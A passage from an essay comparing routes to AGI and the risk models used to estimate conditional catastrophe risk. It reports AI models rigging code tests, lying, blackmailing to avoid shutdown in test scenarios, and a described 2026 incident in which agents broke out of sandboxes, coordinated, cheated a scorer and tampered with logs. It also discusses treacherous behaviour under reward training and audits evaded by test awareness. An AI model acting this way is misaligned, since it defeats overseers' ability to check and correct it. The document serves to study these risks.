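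The more practical objection is that research towards emulation might produce neuromorphic AGI by accident. Bostrom therefore suggests that promoting de novo AGI might be better even if emulation is safer. Settling this takes probabilities as well as a ranking of the routes, and Eth gives only the ranking. Suppose, with invented figures, that the total risk is 0.20 with emulation first, 0.40 with de novo AGI first and 0.60 with neuromorphic AGI first. Trying for emulation is then worthwhile if the chance of getting neuromorphic AGI instead is below 50%. If the neuromorphic risk is 0.90, the limit drops to about 29%, even though the ranking is the same.

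Eth instead suggests that nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that would record activity inside the cells of a living brain, might favour emulation. He thinks emulation is unlikely to succeed without them because the brain does much of its information processing inside its cells, while a neuromorphic design could rely on general principles. Probes would also speed up neuromorphic AGI relative to de novo AGI. But he expects neuromorphic AGI and emulation to arrive fairly close together, so a gain of a few years is more likely to change which of those two comes first than to put neuromorphic AGI ahead of de novo AGI. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had argued earlier that automated scanning of preserved brains, combined with laboratory experiments, might be enough for emulation, in which case the probes would matter less.

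Language models are hard to place on the J-curve. Eth put extensions of machine learning under de novo AGI, far from the brain, and a language model's architecture belongs there. But its training data comes from people, and the curve has no axis for similarity to what people write, only for similarity to the brain.

### Seven methods and what each one needs

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises a much larger project that maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about AI catastrophe. The team started from a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and turned its own version into software that can accept probability estimates.

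The model's target is "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. This is close to AGI as defined here, except that a collection of specialised machines would also count. The model includes seven methods for reaching this target, one of which is a catch-all. A method generally succeeds once its hardware and software requirements are both met.

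| Method | Basis for the hardware estimate | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Computation used by evolution from the first neurons to humans, adjusted for engineers' shortcuts | An environment that selects for general intelligence |
| Current deep learning with ordinary advances | A weighted mix of five estimates, reduced for better algorithms | Enough training data of the right kind |
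| Hybrid statistical-symbolic AI | The deep-learning figure, adjusted up or down | Symbolic methods that work |
| Cognitive-science approach | Computation in one human upbringing | Understanding of the relevant psychology |
| Whole brain emulation or simulation | The level of detail at which the brain must be modelled | Scanning, neuroscience, a simulated or robotic body, legal and social acceptance |
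| Neuromorphic AGI | Computation in one human upbringing | Neuroscience of the brain's low-level processes |
| Other methods | None | A new idea that then succeeds |

The "human upbringing" estimate multiplies 86 billion neurons by the computation each performs in a year and by 18 years, then adds a factor for the head start evolution gives a newborn. It is also one of the five estimates for deep learning. The others are based on evolution, the size of the human genome, a neural network scaled to match the brain's computation, and an extension of the trend in current systems' test results. Four of the five come from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines.

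These categories don't exactly match the routes used here. In MTAIR, hybrids combine learned networks with hand-designed symbols, so a descendant of AlphaZero would probably count as current deep learning. A brain-like learner in Byrnes's sense is probably closest to MTAIR's cognitive-science approach, since its "neuromorphic" category covers only designs that copy low-level features of the brain, such as realistic neurons.

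Every method uses the same forecast of available hardware, which is the largest likely project budget divided by the price of computation. The model therefore can't represent a specialised chip that helps deep learning but not brain simulation.

The date of arrival is the earliest date on which any method succeeds, and the team points out that this biases the forecast toward early dates. Suppose two methods would both succeed in 2050, and a forecaster's estimate for each is equally likely to be ten years early or ten years late. There is a three in four chance that at least one estimate is early, so the earlier of the two averages 2045. The method forecast to succeed first may only be the one whose difficulty the forecaster underestimated most.

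Within each method, the bias is instead toward later dates, because a method isn't ready until its last requirement is met. If hardware and software would both actually be ready in 2050, and the forecaster makes the same errors, the later of the two forecast dates averages 2055. The team doesn't know which bias is larger and corrects for neither.

### The rate of new methods

The team makes a separate, rough calculation for the catch-all. AI research arguably began in 1956, and by 2021 it had produced the six named methods. Six methods in 65 years implies about a 9% chance of a new one each year. The team thinks other ways of counting would mostly give estimates within a factor of two of this, or roughly 5% to 18%. It also doubts the assumption that each year's chance is independent of the last.

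At 9% a year, there is about a 90% chance that somebody proposes a new method in the next 25 years. The count can't be used to estimate how often a proposed method succeeds, because none of the six methods counted had produced AGI. The team suggests using the average success rate of the other methods instead, perhaps after a delay of about 20 years while the new method scales up.

The delay matters more than the 9%. If a new method needs 20 years to scale up, only those proposed in the first five years of a 25-year window can arrive in time, and the chance of at least one such candidate is 38%. With a delay of five years, roughly the gap between the transformer and ChatGPT, the chance is 85%. A forecaster who thinks existing data centres would let a new idea scale up quickly should therefore give the catch-all far more weight than one who expects it to mature as slowly as deep learning did.

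### If deep learning fails, what else fails with it?

The MTAIR diagram is most useful for working out where to move probability when one method of reaching AGI looks less likely. The methods share many inputs, so a belief that makes one less likely often does the same to others. The team describes several beliefs that could lead someone to claim that current deep learning can't scale to human-level intelligence, and these beliefs have different consequences for the other methods.

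One possible objection to deep learning as a route to AGI is that few environments or datasets reward general intelligence, and nobody will assemble the right one. MTAIR calls this the *hard paths hypothesis*. It counts equally against evolutionary algorithms, which also need a suitable environment, so someone who rejects deep learning for this reason can't consistently shift that probability to artificial evolution.

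A critic might instead believe that evolution produced human intelligence only through astronomical luck. In the model, this belief raises the estimate of how much computation evolution would normally need, so the evolutionary method requires much more computation. The deep learning estimate also rises if the critic bases it on evolution.

Or the critic might think that gradient descent gets stuck where evolution would not. That belief doesn't change the hardware requirement for the evolutionary method, but it raises the requirement for hybrids of neural networks and symbols, because the model derives that requirement from deep learning's. This would be awkward for a critic like Gary Marcus, who expects AGI to come from such a hybrid, although he could answer that the symbolic part stops the system from getting stuck. The model has an adjustable factor that could represent this answer.

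None of these beliefs directly changes the hardware estimates for the cognitive-science and neuromorphic methods, which are based on a human upbringing. But nearly all the estimates depend on how hard it is to improve a system's intelligence slightly when it is already near the human level. If deep learning stalled and forecasters took this as evidence that such improvements are hard, they would have to lower the probabilities they give most of the other methods too, and more of the displaced probability would go to "no AGI within the window".

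### From the kind of machine to the catastrophe

MTAIR also links the kind of AI to the danger. In the model, the kind that arrives first influences which safety research programmes have to succeed and whether advanced AI is concentrated in one project or spread among many.

In the part of the model on failures, a misaligned system arises only if the technology arrives, people cannot correct its behaviour as they go, and nobody has aligned it in advance. Correction is more likely if the early systems imitate or emulate humans, because such systems may advance safety research faster than they advance AI's abilities. This is the model's clearest link between a route and its conditional risk, and it involves both the first system's own behaviour and the help it gives with later systems.

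The model then separates outcomes by who holds power. One project or coalition may gain a decisive advantage, and in the model this leads to an existential catastrophe if that project is misaligned. If nobody gains such an advantage, humanity may still lose control gradually to many AI systems, lose it when those systems seize power together, or use up most of what it values in competition. A route that spreads AI widely therefore moves some risk from the first group of outcomes to the second, without necessarily lowering the total.

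The model's outputs are points of no return, after which the team considers an existential catastrophe very likely. The model doesn't represent the catastrophe itself in detail.

Many of the numbers were missing when the team described the model in 2021. The team assigned no probability to any of the seven methods and had not settled on a success rate for unknown methods. It was unsure how to estimate the chance of finding the right software for hybrids or for the cognitive-science approach, and asked readers for suggestions. A team member said they had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal interviews with experts. The module for deciding whether the AI would behave like an agent pursuing a goal was also unfinished, which is where Byrnes's distinction between imitating people and planning for reward would matter most.

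The model combines its forecast of specific methods with two forecasts that don't depend on the method. One of these compares AI with ambitious scientific projects such as nuclear energy and the search for a cancer cure. In a rough example, the team starts from a success rate of about 2.3% a year for such projects, lowers it because AI has gone unsolved since 1956, and arrives at about 0.9% for 2022. A run of the model that relies on this figure produces a date but doesn't specify the kind of AI, which later modules require as an input. The team asked for suggestions on this structural gap too.

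### Expert ratings of technical paradigms

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, collected ratings for different technical methods. They listed 47 possible conditions of future AI development, grouped into 14 dimensions such as timing, geopolitics and safety technique, and asked people to rate how likely each condition was and how large its impact would be. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Respondents came from AI companies, universities, government and online AI-safety forums, and their self-reported expertise ranged from basic to expert.

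One dimension was the technical paradigm. Current machine learning might scale to AGI, it might need something more, such as common-sense reasoning or genetic algorithms, or AGI might need an entirely new approach.

| Paradigm | Likelihood rating | Impact rating |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods scale up | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Entirely new approach | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Current methods plus something else | 0.72 | 0.42 |

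Each impact rating was for the effect a condition, such as a paradigm, would have on society and security if it occurred. High impact seems to have meant harm, since international cooperation and ideal governance got some of the lowest ratings. So the table resembles a set of route probabilities and conditional risks. If the ratings were actual probabilities and risks, doubt about current methods would lower the total risk considerably. Any probability shifted from current methods to the other two paradigms, in proportion to their likelihood ratings, would go from a risk of 0.76 to an average of about 0.38.

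That calculation doesn't work with these numbers. The likelihood ratings add up to 1.82, because respondents rated each condition independently and some conditions overlap. The impact question covered any effect on society and security, not only catastrophe. Kilian and colleagues also presented the task as ranking the best, middle and worst conditions in a group, so a rating of 0.76 against 0.34 may mean little more than that respondents considered the first condition the worst of the three.

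Timing probably also influenced the ratings. Respondents gave advanced AI within 20 years an impact rating of 0.78, compared with 0.34 for advanced AI after more than 40 years. Kilian and colleagues then grouped conditions with similar patterns of ratings. Current methods were in the same group as short timelines, a sudden takeoff and an arms race, while a new paradigm was grouped with long timelines and international cooperation. Respondents may have considered current methods dangerous because they expected those methods to work soon. The survey did not include combinations such as current methods taking 40 years or a new paradigm taking five.

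The study then paired conditions to build scenarios and gave each pair the average of its two conditions' ratings. Human-level AGI had a likelihood rating of 0.51 and a competitive, fairly rapid takeoff had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all, so 0.53 can't be the pair's probability. This matters little for sorting conditions into scenarios, which was the study's purpose. But because the pairs' ratings were averages, nobody rated the impact of a particular paradigm combined with a particular speed of takeoff, and a forecaster needs such ratings to estimate conditional risks.

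### Splitting the steps to catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a method that engineers apply to nuclear power plants. The catastrophe is at the top of the tree, and below it are the events that could combine to cause it. The events are connected by AND gates, which require every event beneath them, and OR gates, which require only one.

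A catastrophe in their tree requires six things. It must be possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself, and people must build an AI that can start that process. Containment must fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on them. They assume in the model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so their definition is narrower than the one used here.

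The tree distinguishes kinds of AI only where people build the first self-improving system. That system might be an AGI, a specialist in AI research with little general ability, a neuromorphic AI or a whole brain emulation, and catch-all categories cover anything else. Barrett and Baum note that a neuromorphic AI might think in human patterns without having human motivations, which could make safe goals harder to achieve.

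The tree can't represent that observation. All the kinds of AI feed into one event, "seed AI is created", and the goal-safety branches after it don't depend on the kind of AI. They cover three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each could fail, and failure before or during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 30 possibilities. Anyone filling in probabilities would have to use the same chance of unsafe goals for an emulated person as for a neuromorphic machine. In principle, this could be fixed by copying the goal-safety branch under each kind of AI and giving each copy its own probabilities, but with six kinds of AI there would be 180 possibilities.

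Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They named quantification as an important next task. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, says analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still hard to use directly for choosing between policies or setting risk thresholds.

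Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the probability of catastrophe. He sets out a chain of premises leading from the feasibility of advanced AI to catastrophe, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies these probabilities. The premises concern what the systems can do and how people deploy them, but don't specify a technical route.

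A chain like this can still give the right total, but mixing routes makes mistakes easy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two routes are equally likely. On the first, AGI has a 0.2 chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned AGI has a 0.2 chance of taking control. On the second, both chances are 0.8. The true total is the average of 0.04 and 0.64, or 0.34. A forecaster who averages each step across the routes before multiplying gets 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25.

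The mistake is in the second step. The second route accounts for four-fifths of the misaligned cases, so the chance of takeover given misalignment is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Multiplying that by the 0.5 chance of misalignment gives the correct 0.34. A forecaster using a single chain has to adjust the mix of routes in this way at every premise, which is difficult without writing the routes down.

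## The view that language models are the lower-risk route

Before large language models, the most likely path to AGI seemed to be an agent that learned from scratch, by reinforcement learning, in games and simulated worlds. It would pursue a simple objective, such as survival or winning, and know almost nothing about people. Its developers would have to teach it what humans care about before they could try to make it care too. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, recalls this prospect in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) and argues that language models make alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) a lot easier than it would have been with such agents.

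### Values learned from text

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people want and what they think is fair. Leike points out that the model picks up this knowledge just by learning to predict text. A freshly trained model also isn't pursuing goals of its own in the world, and developers can train it to behave more nicely with surprisingly little effort.

Leike's best evidence is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Training with about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes raised people's preference scores as much as making the model over 100 times larger. Leike says even a factor of five would have amazed him.

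Byrnes expects AGI to come by another route and to be dangerous, but *Foom & Doom 2* explains well why language models need so little human feedback. A text predictor writes what people would write without having to want to imitate anyone. It picks up the habits and desires behind human writing, and people who behave decently in text mostly keep doing so when the situation changes. Human feedback then only has to favour some of these existing patterns over others.

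Ordinary language also makes it easier to give instructions. In reinforcement learning, programmers have to express a goal as a formula for reward, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* collects examples of how this goes wrong. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so the agent flipped the brick over. An agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets because each hit scored points. A language model can be told to stack the bricks and can interpret the instruction as intended.

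### Help with the next system

Leike wants to build a model that is better than people at alignment research and have it work on aligning its successors. He doesn't claim that anybody can align a superintelligence directly. In terms of the two-step formula, he claims that the danger from the first system, *a*, can be small, and that its help will greatly reduce the danger from the next, *b*.

Such a model could be fairly limited. It wouldn't need an internet connection, long-term memory or goals of its own. It also wouldn't have to compete with other products, so its developers could afford a safer training method even if it cost more.

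The plan works only if checking research is easier than doing it. Leike cites the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. But the conference rejects roughly three in four papers, so two committees deciding at random at that rate would agree about 62% of the time. Leike also concedes that checking is much harder when the author is trying to deceive the reviewer. A malicious system could hide a flaw where no human reviewer would think to look. The plan therefore needs a first system that isn't trying to fool its reviewers, and help with *b* can't make up for a large *a*.

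By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* he reported that the company's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code. He thought an automated alignment researcher was in sight. One reader warned that a thousand copies of one model may all make the same subtle mistake and approve each other's work, a problem that better models won't necessarily fix. Human science, by contrast, corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes.

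### Reasoning that people can read

Paul Christiano, whose research centre set up the evaluation team that later became METR, made a more specific case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote about *language-model agents*, programs that split a task into steps people understand, give each step to a language model, and pass the results along in ordinary text.

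An agent of this kind takes each step because a person who understood the goal would approve of it, so there is no overall score for it to exploit. People can read the plan and intervene partway through. Some of the agent's ability comes from how the steps fit together, so the model inside can be weaker. Christiano thinks this matters because the danger of a model that only pretends to be aligned grows with the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit. He thinks AI with a given level of ability is safer the more it relies on this kind of structure and the less on larger models.

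Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on a similar argument. They start from Carlsmith's chain of premises, assuming that AGI arrives:

- a 0.4 chance that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones
- a 0.65 chance that some systems then meet situations that lead them to seek power
- a 0.4 chance that this permanently disempowers humanity
- a 0.95 chance that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe

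The product is about 10%. They think language agents should lower it roughly tenfold, because these agents keep their goals and plans as readable sentences. They would cut the 0.65 moderately and both of the 0.4s a great deal. If the 0.65 fell to 0.5, each 0.4 would have to fall to about 0.14 for the product to reach 1%. Those are large reductions to base on an architecture that, when they wrote, was mostly used to run characters in a simulated village.

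The 1% figure also covers only loss of control, as Kirk-Giannini states explicitly in a reply to a critic who argues that better-aligned AI is easier to misuse. An obedient AGI whose owner wanted to kill people would still add to the conditional risk of this route.

Developers don't have to build agents in Christiano's way, and a slower, more readable system may lose to a faster one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Christiano that the fastest way to get capable agents was to train them end to end by reinforcement learning in complicated environments. Habryka called this "among the worst ways AI could develop" for alignment. He also expected models' written reasoning to become a less faithful record of what they were computing. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would improve performance only marginally, probably less than human feedback had.

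Both were partly right. Christiano predicted that reasoning in words would increasingly outperform answering immediately, and the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 fit that prediction well. But much of those models' skill comes from reinforcement learning on whole tasks, as Habryka expected, and Leike wrote in a 2026 post that reinforcement learning had become much more important than it was in 2022.

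This matters because Christiano had in mind *process-based* training, a kind of reinforcement learning in which an overseer judges each action on its merits, perhaps after reading a justification, and the reward never depends on the action's outcome. He thinks this is about as safe as imitation. Training on checkable answers is nearly the opposite, since it rewards a correct result however the model reached it.

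### Access to the weights

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose were more optimistic still. Their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose compared training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't edit a child's brain and must rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. Developers can read every weight in a network, calculate which changes would alter its behaviour, and make them. They can also reset the model's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

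Pope and Belrose think this makes a secret plan unlikely to survive. If part of a network were devoted to plotting murder, gradient descent would repurpose that part to improve the model's performance. Each generation of controllable AI could also help people control the next.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding them. Byrnes agrees, and says it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". The argument about gradient descent also assumes that plotting makes the model worse at its training tasks. If plotting made the model better at them, gradient descent would strengthen the plotting.

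Byrnes's main reason for rejecting the 1% figure is that some people wouldn't control their AI even if control were easy. Someone desperate to win a war or get rich might build an AI that pursues the same goal just as relentlessly, and somebody else would build one just to see what happened. For AGI built like today's language models, he finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible, and many of the pessimistic ones too. He leaves that debate to others because he doesn't expect AGI to arrive that way.

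Belrose, replying under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, flatly denied that the argument depends on AGI resembling a language model. She says it applies to any system whose network developers can adjust directly. If she is right, the risk is low for most routes, and language models have no special advantage over a brain-like learner that engineers can edit in the same way. Her argument would lower every conditional risk in the table but give no reason to prefer one route.

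In the same discussion, another commenter was optimistic about AI no smarter than people but still put the risk at around 15% if current trends continued. Companies would want to run huge numbers of these systems at high speed, which would make them much harder to supervise than the same number of human employees.

### Expensive, visible training

The last advantage comes from the cost and scarcity of computing power, not from what a language model learns. Christiano thinks the risk would have been lower if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a larger research community and many more of that era's slower computers. Scaling up further would soon have become prohibitively expensive, so progress would have been more difficult, and regulating it would have been easier. There would also have been fewer copies of the AI, because each one would have used a larger share of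 the world's computers.

The same reasoning favours any route that depends on huge, easily found data centres. One commenter suggested that countries could ban heavily funded reinforcement-learning projects, and pointed out how few countries have nuclear weapons despite their advantages. Christiano was open to the comparison, but said that anything on the scale of nuclear non-proliferation would still count as strong global coordination.

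Heavier reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of computing power, so governments can still see the training happening. But this visibility only helps if they are willing to act on what they see, and only before training is over. Afterward, anyone who steals the weights can run a copy on far less hardware than training required.

### When training rewards success

The other advantages depend mostly on human text, so they last only as long as most of what a model does comes from human text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes three stages of training that could change this. He sorts a model's behaviour into nice behaviour that stays nice (here called "genuine"), nice behaviour that turns to betrayal when an opportunity arises ("treacherous"), and everything else, such as incoherence and bad temper ("other").

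Text prediction produces a lot of "other" behaviour, but far more genuine behaviour than treacherous, because people mostly behave that way in text. Human feedback then selects for niceness, which removes most of the "other" behaviour. The ratio of genuine to treacherous behaviour stays the same, because the two look identical to raters until there is an opportunity for treachery. Training on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects treacherous behaviour to grow at this stage at the expense of the other two kinds.

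He draws this as three pie charts without numbers. In the invented figures below, treacherous behaviour succeeds twice as often as any other behaviour during the final stage, and each round of training increases the share of the behaviours that succeeded.

| Stage | Genuine | Treacherous | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| After text prediction | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| After human feedback | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
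| After one round of training for success | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| After four rounds | 35% | 63% | 2% |

Human feedback makes the model look far better but leaves the ratio of genuine to treacherous behaviour at nine to one. Each round of training for success then halves the ratio. If treacherous behaviour succeeded no more often than genuine behaviour, the ratio would stay at nine to one however long training lasted. The argument therefore depends on how much more often treacherous behaviour succeeds during training.

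Byrnes calls this an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence but worsen the ratio. He expects the ratio to worsen less in future, because some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and developers will presumably fix them. He doubts that developers can eliminate the effect entirely, because an AI pursuing almost any task could do it better if it secretly gathered more resources.

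This picture's main weakness is that it treats cheating and treachery as the same thing. Byrnes's evidence from real models is heavy users' reports that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. A model that fakes a test result is misbehaving, but it may have no goal of seizing power when it gets the chance. Byrnes connects the two with a theoretical argument about what agents trained purely on reward would want. He agrees with most alignment researchers that today's language models are generally not scheming. His warning is about models that surpass people, which he thinks would need far more selection for competence and owe far less to human text.

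### The record so far

Leike had the same worry in 2025. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning showed worrying signs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to rig the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it.

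He says the memo aged badly. Anthropic's main measure is an automated audit, in which one AI puts a model into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was far better aligned than the models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Simple remedies also had large effects. For example, after Anthropic added training data aimed at the kind of misbehaviour behind the blackmail, the rate fell to essentially zero.

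This is evidence against the invented table, in which nothing counteracts treacherous behaviour as it grows. But the audits can miss the behaviour Byrnes is worried about, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.5, found a training dataset that was making the model much more aware of tests, and removed it. The model became less aware of tests and also less misaligned, so Leike thinks the effect is fairly minor for Anthropic's models. He doesn't make this claim about other companies' models. A less tractable problem is that developers who keep adjusting a model until its audits look good will get good audits whether or not they have fixed the behaviour that the audits miss.

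Leike also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly concludes that more capable models have so far been better aligned, but that alignment hasn't improved fast enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, also calls most current models "pretty well aligned".

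### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills in sandboxes that should have kept them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend a total of six days on its premises. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

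According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept their cheating, which included trying to tamper with logs. This is roughly what one would expect from Byrnes's third stage, with success on the task outweighing whatever norms the agents had learned from human text. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the agents' shared human concepts would stop them, since they presumably had a concept of cheating.

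The incident also gives the optimists some support. The agents reasoned and wrote to each other in words, which the investigators say gave them a pretty good overall picture of how the agents thought about helping one another and whether they knew their behaviour was unwanted. If MuZero had formed a plot in its internal states, investigators would have had no comparable text to read. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong also noticed that one agent had refused to take part, calling the activity malicious. But the investigators needed other AIs to help them get through the material, and had to assume those AIs weren't sabotaging the work. They expect this kind of oversight to get harder.

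The figure of 700 out of 1,200 should not be treated as a rate of misbehaviour. The agents were reading each other's messages, so this was closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions. The test also rewarded breaking into software, so it is weak evidence of how they would behave while doing someone's accounts. OpenAI controlled the investigators' access, and one reader on LessWrong criticised the company for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

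The investigation also didn't settle the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs led to such behaviour. Byrnes's account predicts that they can. If the cause turned out to be a few badly designed training tasks, developers could fix them, and the incident would be weaker evidence about the route as a whole. One of the investigators nevertheless calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

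### A baseline for the other routes

None of the published figures is quite an estimate of the risk if AGI comes from language models. Pope and Belrose's 1% is for extinction from AI in general. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's 1% is for loss of control, and they reached it before reinforcement learning became so important. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Greenblatt has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He thinks the risk depends a great deal on how much effort people make, and the 7% assumes a large effort.

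Conditional risk applies to the language model that becomes AGI, so a forecaster can easily go wrong by basing the estimate on today's chatbots. If text prediction and a little feedback were enough to reach AGI, the optimists' case would apply almost in full. But developers have been adding reinforcement learning because it makes models more capable, so a language model that reached AGI would probably have had much more of it than any current model.

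The earlier worked example gave 80% of this route's probability to an imitative version with a risk of 0.10 and 20% to a version using heavy reinforcement learning with a risk of 0.35, for an average risk of 0.15. The developments since 2024 are a good reason to reverse those shares. Doing so raises the average to 0.30, with the risk of each version unchanged.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 could also move the 0.35 itself up or down. Anthropic's audits suggest that developers can correct much of the damage that reinforcement learning does, at least while they can still understand what their models are doing. The July attack shows how much harm can follow when they don't correct it. Someone who gives more weight to the audits might lower the figure to 0.20, which would make the average 0.18, while someone persuaded more by the attack might raise it to 0.50, for an average of 0.42.

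That range affects every comparison with another route. Suppose a brain-like learner has a conditional risk of 0.50, and a critique lowers the probability of both versions of the language-model route in proportion, with the displaced probability split between the brain-like learner and "no AGI within the window". If the language-model route has a conditional risk of 0.18, the total risk falls only if more than 64% of the displaced probability goes to "no AGI within the window". If its conditional risk is 0.42, anything above 16% is enough.

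## The view that a brain-like or search-based successor would be more dangerous

The 0.50 for a brain-like learner in these examples is invented, and Steven Byrnes would put it much higher. His *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) argues that brain-like AGI would arrive suddenly, built by a small group with little hardware. *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) argues that it would be ruthless unless someone first solves an open research problem. The first claim is mostly about whether anyone could stop the system, and the second is about whether it would be dangerous. A forecaster can accept either claim without the other, and the evidence for them is quite different.

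### Knowing what people want without caring

Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would be dangerous because it would get its skill from reinforcement learning, not imitation. Language models copy human writing directly, but he says people imitate each other because they want to, and that this desire comes from the brain's reward system. For example, someone who watches a skateboarder may take up skateboarding if they admire him, but avoid it if they despise him.

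His example is a man called Ahmed who is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that people who stand in the queue get ice cream after a few minutes, which is useful if the observer likes ice cream. But this gives the observer no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. The observer could learn everything about Ahmed's hopes and still not care, much as a hunter can study an animal and still kill it.

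By default, a brain-like AGI would be this kind of observer. It could understand human values very well and treat people as one more mechanism to manipulate. Byrnes even says that if such a system seemed nice, it would almost certainly be play-acting, unless researchers had found new alignment techniques by then. This step raises the conditional risk the most, because the system would lack the decency that language models pick up from human text.

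The gap between knowing and caring is real. Byrnes mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy and instead made them better at faking it. But the claim that a brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default rests on a theoretical argument about a machine that doesn't exist.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that developers would leave imitation out. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he says basically every method lets them mix imitation with reinforcement learning. He expects they would train an early brain-like design on a huge amount of human data because it would become useful sooner. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and says "huh?" He says she would learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words instead. Greenblatt answers that what matters is whether engineers can find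 a use for the data, not whether the brain's own algorithm uses imitation.

Greenblatt was arguing about speed, but his point also applies to values, since a system that picked up many of its habits from human text might also pick up some decency. The history of Go programs offers some evidence for each side. The original AlphaGo began by imitating human players, as Greenblatt would expect, but AlphaGo Zero later learned without human games.

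### A reward written in code

Byrnes expects the reward function for a brain-like AGI to be ordinary program code. The system's goals would then follow from what the code literally rewards, which would bring back failures like that of the boat that circled a lagoon for points.

One alternative is a reward model trained on human judgements, like the ones developers use for chatbots. Byrnes thinks this works for chatbots only because it makes small adjustments to behaviour they have already learned. If developers optimise too hard for the reward model's score, the chatbot learns to produce nonsense that scores well, such as "bean" printed over and over. A brain-like learner would start with no useful behaviour, so training on the reward would have to be strong enough to build all of it. An algorithm capable of that would also find clever ways to score well that developers didn't intend, and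 these would be more dangerous than nonsense.

The judges also can't penalise bad behaviour they don't see. A reward meant to teach "don't do bad things" fits "don't get caught doing bad things" equally well, and Byrnes argues that a powerful learner would learn the second.

Even a good reward function might not be enough to make such a system safe. These systems choose between plans using a learned prediction of reward, and the actual reward corrects the prediction only after the system has acted. That is soon enough for most mistakes, but too late if the system has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function. The system might also avoid experiences that would change its goals, as people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts.

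Greenblatt thinks many or most of the safety techniques he works on would transfer to a system like MuZero. His examples are human feedback, tools for inspecting networks, and *control*, meaning precautions that limit the damage an AI can do even if it is misaligned. He groups MuZero and language models together as machine learning. Byrnes finds this baffling because he thinks they are wildly different when it comes to alignment.

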